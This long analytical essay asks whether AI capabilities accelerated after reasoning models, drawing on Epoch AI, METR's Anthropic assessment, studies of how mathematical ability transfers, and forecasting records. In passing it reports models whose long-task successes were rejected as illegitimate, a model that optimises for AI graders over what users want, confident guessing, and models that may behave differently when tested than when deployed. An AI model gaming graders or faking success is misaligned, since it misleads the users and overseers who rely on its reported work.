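If training models to reason brought out so much ability, progress should have changed pace around September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI looked for such a change in its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* Curves of almost any shape can fit a few years of noisy scores, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted scores it had not yet been fitted to.

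### Four measures and eight curves

They used four measures of ability. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They built the third from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath, using the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ECI. The fourth came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

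To each measure they fitted eight curves:

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each improve at their own steady pace |
| Broken line | The pace is steady, with at most one break |
| Log-augmented line | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
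| Power law | The pace rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Scores become infinite on a particular date |

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of the next six months. They then repeated the process, adding one data point and refitting the curves each time, until the data ran out. They also prepared the data in four ways and checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve performed best.

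Progress on three of the measures had clearly sped up since 2023. Two separate trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The size of the jump is uncertain. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, a score of 136.6, with a 90% range of 133 to 138. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 130 three months earlier. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, which would account for 1.5 points of the gain. The remaining jump of about 5 points equals about ten months of progress at the old rate, though the range for o1-mini's score is consistent with anything from three to thirteen months.

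WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in its trend. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

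### A break is hard to tell from a bend

Epoch AI could not establish the exact shape of the acceleration, because several of the smoothly rising curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. For example, suppose an index rises by 7 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for two more. The best-fitting quadratic stays within 1.5 points of those two lines, which is less than the uncertainty in a single ECI score, about 3 points either way.

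The two forecasts do diverge later. Six months after the data end, the quadratic is about 3 points above the broken line, which is still no more than the uncertainty in one score. The gap grows to 6 points after a year and after two years to 15, a full year of progress at the faster pace. So a six-month test can show that progress sped up, but not whether it will keep speeding up, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

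The winning curve also had the benefit of hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the eight curves in 2026, when reasoning models were well known. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line through models that did not exist yet.

The estimated date of a break also depends on the type of curve fitted. Another Epoch AI analysis, which allowed a single break, found that the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. April is five months before the first reasoning models, but they could still have set off the ECI's acceleration, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to meet scores that jumped later. For example, if the pace was 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it, a 3-point jump in September would move the apparent break back by 3/7 of a year, or about five months.

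The curves also can't identify a cause, because over the same few months developers did more reinforcement learning and models began writing out long reasoning and using more compute per question. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides better evidence by measuring time horizons when models must answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons doubled about half as fast as METR's original estimate for models that can write out their reasoning, which was once every 182 days, and the two trends separated after GPT-4. Redwood's questions differ from METR's software tasks, and some test factual recall, but the result is what one would expect if most of the later gains came from written reasoning.

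### The time-horizon record

The time horizon in METR's series at first doubled about every seven months. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that, by August 2025, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. He had thought the horizon might reach eight hours by then, given how much developers were spending on reinforcement learning.

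| Period | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2023 onwards, METR's old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 2023 onwards, METR's new tasks (January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2023 onwards, as of October 2026 | 129 days | 7.1 times |

The two rows for METR's old and new tasks start from the same year. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January 2026, the estimated pace since 2023 rose by about 25%, while the estimated doubling time for the whole record stayed at 196 days. An apparent acceleration of that size can therefore come just from a better set of tasks.

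METR put the time horizon for a 50% chance of success at about six and a half hours for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then found a mistake in its calculation, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At the current pace, the correction equals about five weeks of progress. For an 80% chance of success, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about an hour and ten minutes.

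The series then became much less useful, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Metavert notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have no time horizon. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, because the model had not done the work legitimately. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

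Some critics think the horizons were never a good guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal OpenAI figures for the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than expected from METR's trend. Both sets of figures could be right, because tasks with a clear pass or fail leave out much of what makes a job messy. Progress would then have accelerated on well-defined tasks, but less on real work.

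### A second acceleration, at Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent change comes from METR's study of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied the company's internal data, including compute figures and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

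The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). That is about two years of progress in one, the rate at which Anthropic set a threshold for stricter security and monitoring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

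METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic's researchers mostly use models as assistants, and people still direct the work. In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual speed-ups are not the same as a speed-up for the whole company.

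Twelve times is less absurd than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would need to be for AI to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If s is the yearly growth from algorithms, c is the growth from compute, and c stays the same, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of:

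(2(s + c) − c) / s = 2 + c / s

This is 3 if compute contributed as much as algorithms, and 2.5 if it contributed half as much. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. But researchers also need compute to run experiments, and AI does not supply more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research speeds up. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers have to work roughly ten times as fast, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

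The calculation shows how much AI would have to be helping to explain the acceleration, but not that AI caused it. The amount is very large for something that mostly assists people. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers only two or three times as fast, that would point to another cause.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's answer because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, this included the reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would risk showing other companies how to go faster. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell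 exactly how much.

METR's researchers had doubts too. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the speed-up, and Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If its normal pace was a fifth higher than measured, the speed-up would be 1.6 instead of 1.9. On the other hand, METR might be underestimating the effect of AI taking over more of the research. In METR's favour, Zvi notes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

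### Release dates and unreleased models

The figure of 1.9 depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher number by adding these newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026.

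If Anthropic had sped up but also held its models back for longer, the change might not be visible from its released models alone. Suppose a company doubles its pace from 14 to 28 points a year, and over the same year goes from releasing models immediately to releasing them after six months. At the end of the year, its best internal model has gained 28 points, but the public gets the model from six months earlier, which has gained 14, the same as in a year at the old pace.

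Release delays can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 14 points a year. It finishes one model in January but releases it in July, then finishes the next in September and releases it at once. The models were finished eight months apart and differ by about 9.3 points, but they were released only two months apart, so the apparent pace is 56 points a year.

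A related problem is that when companies release models more often, a count of new records can make progress look faster. To correct for this, Epoch AI's study included a version of the data with a straight line drawn between successive records and equal weight given to every day. The 2024 acceleration still appeared, but this correction can't recover the date on which a company first had a model.

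Mixing two kinds of dates would also distort the trend. If a chart dated older models by their release and the newest one by the end of its training, two months before any release, twelve months of progress would appear to have taken ten. The line would be 20% steeper even though the company had not sped up.

Zvi says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos, the family that succeeded Opus as its largest, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a compromise also fits well, with a jump at Mythos and a pace 1.63 times as fast afterwards. In this version, part of the apparent doubling was a one-off gain from a new model family, which Anthropic would not get every year.

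### Did each company speed up once?

The combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if no single company's growth rate does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI was growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

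The record ECI score can behave the same way, because it belongs to whichever company is ahead. If one company scores 150 and gains 14 points a year, and another scores 143 and gains 28, the second takes the lead after six months. The record then rises twice as fast, although each company is improving at the same rate as before.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separated the companies in this way and found a different pattern. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI then held the record for a while, the whole industry seemed to speed up. Anthropic's pace showed no such change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI, without internal models. On this account, no company has sped up twice, so the two doublings have not combined to make the record rise at four times its original pace.

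Hardly anyone thinks AI research assistants caused OpenAI's acceleration, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause. Anthropic could have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning a year later.

OpenAI's recent scores give this some support, because the company does not seem to have doubled its pace again since 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it gained about 11 points on the ECI, or 12 a year. Astra then added about 8 points in two months. Over all thirteen months, OpenAI gained between 17 and 18 points a year, only a quarter faster than the trend of 14. If AI assistance could double a company's pace, OpenAI ought to have benefited too, unless its internal models were less useful or it relied on them less. The step to Astra could be the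 start of such a speedup, but one step is not enough to tell.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, eight months before Anthropic's pace changed. For nostalgebraist's explanation to hold, Anthropic must have scaled up this kind of training later rather than discovered it later. METR was in a good position to check this because it saw internal figures on reinforcement learning and on how Anthropic divided its training compute, but the public is not in a good position to check it.

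METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that a research breakthrough, new data or a round of hiring might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. This argument is not convincing on the public evidence alone, because OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 also lasted, without much help from AI. The evidence that Anthropic redacted may give METR a better argument.

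Anthropic's speedup is fairly well established, and reasoning training could explain the start of it at least as well as AI assistance. METR's view that AI is now the main cause deserves weight because its staff examined the data and changed their minds, but the published evidence alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If Anthropic is getting a delayed gain from reasoning training, its scores should keep rising at a steady 29 points a year, the rate dprkay reads from METR's chart. If better models keep speeding up the research, that rate should keep increasing. If it doubled again over the next year, the two predictions would differ by less than one point after three months, about 3 points after six months (roughly the uncertainty in a single score), and about 13 points after a year.

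## Do leaps in mathematics carry over to other kinds of thinking?

When the Riemann proof came out in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". His reasons are quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. People had been naming this problem as a warning sign for three decades, which makes it harder to argue that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is 90% enriched, but the same process might soon produce it.

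In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that the kind of intelligence used to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Williams does not commit to either view.

Nobody can say that Yudkowsky chose the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign after the fact, because people named it in advance. But people can be wrong about what it takes to pass a test, even one chosen in advance. Researchers chose Winograd schemas as a test of common sense before any program could pass it, and the programs that passed turned out not to have much common sense.

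The two views are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and most of wedding planning can't be tested that way. His main worry is that the work of building better AI can be.

### Why a leap might stay in subjects a computer can mark

In mathematics and programming, verifiable rewards give developers an almost unlimited supply of training signal, because a computer marks every attempt and developers can generate more problems when they run out. A wedding plan can't be marked this way, so the couple learns only months later whether it worked, and even then they can't easily tell which of their many decisions made the difference.

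There are too many attempts for people to mark. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during its training. At ten minutes per answer, one person would need about 440 years of full-time work to judge them all.

Another AI model could mark the answers, but its mistakes would matter most where the first model is weakest. Suppose the marker accepts every good answer and 2% of the bad ones. If half of the answers are good, 98% of those it accepts are good. But if only 1% are good, about two-thirds of the accepted answers are bad, and training reinforces those too. A slightly unreliable marker can therefore improve an ability that a model already has, but it is a poor way to produce a qualitative leap.

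Zvi describes a problem of this sort in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He thinks it can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what someone is asking for. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

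*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes a broader explanation for AI's uneven abilities. Some brain functions strongly affect what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so a model trained on records of behaviour learns little about them. Examples include monitoring one's own thinking, lifelong learning and social reasoning. The paper also argues that current benchmarks mostly test what AI has already mastered. If so, high scores would hide the gaps in its abilities.

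### How workers rated AI on ordinary tasks

If leaps happen mainly in checkable subjects, progress on ordinary office work should look more gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. Researchers in MIT's FutureTech group started with a US government list of 18,786 job tasks and used GPT-4 to pick out those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They then used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into realistic examples of about 150 words that included all the necessary information.

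The researchers gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and limited each answer to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. Workers rated 60% of the answers as usable without edits and 27% as better than an average worker's.

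Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models:

log-odds of acceptance = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person)

This gives an acceptance rate of 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's software and research tasks and found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. The table shows what each slope would mean for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

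| Time the task takes a person | Slope of −0.27 (MIT) | Slope of −1.08 (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

When the curve is steep, models nearly always succeed on very short tasks and nearly always fail on very long ones. An improvement therefore mainly affects tasks of intermediate length, and workers who do those tasks may find that AI can suddenly do them too. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. When the curve is flat, few tasks have success rates near 0% or 100%, so a better model does slightly better on almost all tasks, which they call a rising tide.

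The results suggest broad, gradual improvement. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

The contrast with METR is big but less dramatic than the names suggest, because even METR's rise is not very sudden in calendar time. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, a slope of −1.08 means that success on tasks of a given length takes nearly five years to rise from 10% to 90%. In the MIT data, the same rise would take about twelve years.

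A flat curve also makes task length a misleading measure of how fast AI is improving. In the MIT study, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's time horizon. But with each doubling, the success rate on any particular task rose by only about two percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

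The study's smooth average could hide sudden progress on single tasks, because each model answered a given example only once. A 60% success rate could mean that a model has a 60% chance of success on every task, or that it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. The newest models in the study also came out nine months before AI solved its first well-known open problem, so the results can't show whether the mathematical leaps of 2026 carried over to office work.

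### Why are METR's curves steeper?

Mertens and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the difference. METR's tasks include some that take a person only seconds, but the slope was still −0.99 without the shortest ones. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Combining many models could also flatten it, but with few exceptions the individual models' curves were not noticeably steeper.

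They think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, are more deterministic. Subject matter alone can't explain the gap, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in their study was −0.29.

How the work is scored probably matters more. One bad line can stop a program from working, whereas a manager may accept a memo with one weak paragraph. Extra length therefore adds more ways to fail in programming than in writing. An experienced worker grading an answer may also miss a mistake that an automatic test would catch.

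The MIT examples may have left out the work that makes some tasks long. Someone with a ten-hour job might spend most of it finding files and asking colleagues questions, but the examples supplied that information. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out work with files and software, as well as repeated exchanges with other people. So the flat curve may apply to writing a good answer once the facts are available, and not to the whole job.

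### Messier work inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from AI companies on how their models do in real research work. At Google, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

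Some of this gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the particular area might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap, or seven to nine months of progress at the time horizon's recent pace. The adjustment would not explain the gap's growth, which worries Naam more.

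The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is also a poor guide to its success on longer tasks. If a model succeeds on 80% of 16-minute tasks, a slope of −0.27 implies that it succeeds on 71% of 16-hour tasks, while a slope of −1.08 implies 37%. In the MIT study, even the best models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes, but they succeeded on more than half of the tasks that took people several hours.

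*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a test from the CRUX project. The test gave AI agents the main research questions of two papers not yet published, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

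The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the graders firmly rejected both papers. This is a more realistic test of research than most benchmarks, but it covers only two papers, and the graders may have preferred answers that resembled their own. A single test also can't show whether a gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which matters because the agents they tested predate GPT-6 Astra.

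### Knowing when not to answer

Open-ended work requires noticing when you don't know something, and the best models vary widely in this ability. Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of such cases. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

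Astra was roughly tied for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, so being more capable overall doesn't stop a model from guessing. But Gemini's low rates suggest that the problem is fixable, and penalizing wrong answers in training may be one way to reduce it. If training gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, which is better than the 0 points for admitting ignorance. If the model instead loses a point for a wrong answer, guessing is better only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

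A better reward could help with factual questions because they have known answers. Teaching a model to recognise a weak argument in an essay would be harder.

### Does training on mathematics improve other reasoning?

Many developers hope that teaching a model mathematics will improve its reasoning in general. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) calls this the "math for AI" vision.

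*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other work by comparing models trained for mathematical reasoning on other tasks. Some tasks needed reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning. Others needed much less, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The gains carried over to other subjects in only some of the models.

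Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than models trained to imitate written solutions, regardless of size or training data. This is encouraging for transfer because reinforcement learning is also behind most of the recent progress in mathematics. But these were 2025 models, and none of the tests resembled a week of open-ended research.

In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) studied what carries over. One experiment used two topics, probability and combinatorics, and two methods, invariant reasoning and double counting. Invariant reasoning means looking for something that stays the same as a situation changes. Double counting means working out the same quantity in two ways and comparing the results.

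Practising the method a problem needs helped models more than practising the problem's topic. In the first experiment, for example, practice on combinatorics problems solved by double counting helped more with a probability problem that needs double counting than practice on probability problems solved by invariant reasoning. A second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two other methods, gave the same result. Practising the same method worked better in all 40 comparisons across the two experiments and five base models.

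If this holds outside mathematics, a leap should carry over most easily to subjects that use similar methods, even if their content differs. A leap in mathematics might then help a model more with designing an algorithm than with settling a dispute between coworkers. This is still a guess, because Goudarzi and colleagues tested only mathematical problems.

### Designing proteins

The most impressive recent evidence of broad ability comes from biology. Proteins are chains of chemical units, and the shape a chain folds into determines what the protein can attach to. Scientists have mostly used specialised AI models to design new proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do much of this work with reasoning and ordinary code.

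In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated suitable shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model then proposed sequences of amino acids that would fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of the 322 proteins tested in the laboratory (10.9%) attached to their targets. At least one protein attached to each target, but 18 of the 35 attached to the same one. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, although such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing them.

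Other tasks went better. The model redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. In a computer test of designing proteins around required features, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of those from RFdiffusion. Predicting the complete structure of a protein remained a clear weakness.

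Anthropic's models can also do this kind of work. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, reports that in a test by Xinming Tu of the company Phylo, the latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did.

These results count strongly against the idea that recent models are good only at mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence that progress in mathematics caused the progress in biology. OpenAI says the models' written reasoning draws on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, but a model could also have learned about proteins directly from its training data. Some scientists suspect that certain results reproduce that data. However, in one of OpenAI's tests, the model proposed two sequences for the same new shape. The sequences differed in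 44 places and both showed signs of attaching, which is hard to explain by memory alone.

Protein design also resembles mathematics in that its results can be checked. A computer can roughly test a design before anyone makes the protein, and laboratory experiments can then show fairly clearly whether it works. Success in protein design therefore shows that AI can move into a very different subject, but not that it can do so without reliable checks.

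### The case that matters most

AI research is hard to place on either side of this divide. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to mathematics because both contain many fairly easy discoveries that an extremely persistent AI can find. He therefore expects AI to improve at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics.

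Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests ranking subjects by how much they rely on deduction. Theoretical computer science is close to pure mathematics, and AI produced major results in it the same autumn. Physics is further away because, in the end, only experiments can decide between theories.

By that standard, AI research is in the middle. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's log-perplexity, so Yudkowsky is right that much of the work is testable, although each test requires training a model. But researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing, and no automatic check can grade that choice when they make it. The CRUX agents could run experiments for six days but made little progress on the research questions.

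In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026), Josh Snider argues that it helps that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, because people may be able to use it to make later systems safer. One commenter on his essay doubts this would work, because proving the Riemann hypothesis may be much easier than making AI reliably safe. The results of safety research are also hard to check, since a model that behaves well in every test may behave differently in use.

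## How well did forecasters see the leaps coming, and what do they expect next?

Numerical forecasts about AI now go back far enough to check. Most forecasts of progress in reasoning and mathematics were too slow, and a few were wrong by decades. Forecasts about robots, public opinion and the wider economy were either more accurate or too fast.

Much of the forecasting record comes from *superforecasters*. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first gave this name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a US government tournament to forecast world events. Superforecasters are good at weighing evidence on unfamiliar subjects, but few specialise in AI.

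### Exams and the olympiad

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted scores on the MATH test. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score that month was 50%. Measured in log-odds, the best score had risen nearly four times as much as they expected. They also predicted 57% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the result was 68%.

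According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH had been even lower, and he believed most of his colleagues expected still slower progress. His mid-2022 forecasts for July 2023 were much more accurate. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. A perfectly centered range would have put both at the 50th.

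The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also took place in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published later by the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the probabilities they had given to four results that AI went on to achieve.

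| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In forecasts published in early 2022, Paul Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI would win an olympiad gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, by a factor of about two, but both had thought a gold medal unlikely.

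### Famous problems

AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading venues the year before. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that about one in ten of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

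In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a more frequent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The second round asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The experts' median was 10% by 2027, about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

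The medians don't show how widely the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave a probability of about 81% for 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, was bolder than the panel, putting the chance at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He found little encouragement in the problems' history, since they were about a century old on average and only one of the seven had been solved. He was also unsure whether benchmark scores were informative about problems this hard. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year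 and a half from solving one.

Hassabis's prediction was only a couple of months early, although another company reached the milestone first. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in late 2025. That forecast is not directly comparable with the panel's because it concerned whether AI would solve the next problem, not how soon.

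AI's first successes with open problems should have made the later ones easier to foresee, and some people did adjust their expectations. After the unit distance result in May 2026, a mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that progress would not soon plateau. He expected AI to solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked, and he was proved right within five months.

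Yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everybody. Zvi collected the forecasts. A week beforehand, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so the community's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. The quasi-Riemann result had already shocked Jonathan Keating, but he told Hindustan Times that the full proof was several orders of magnitude more shocking.

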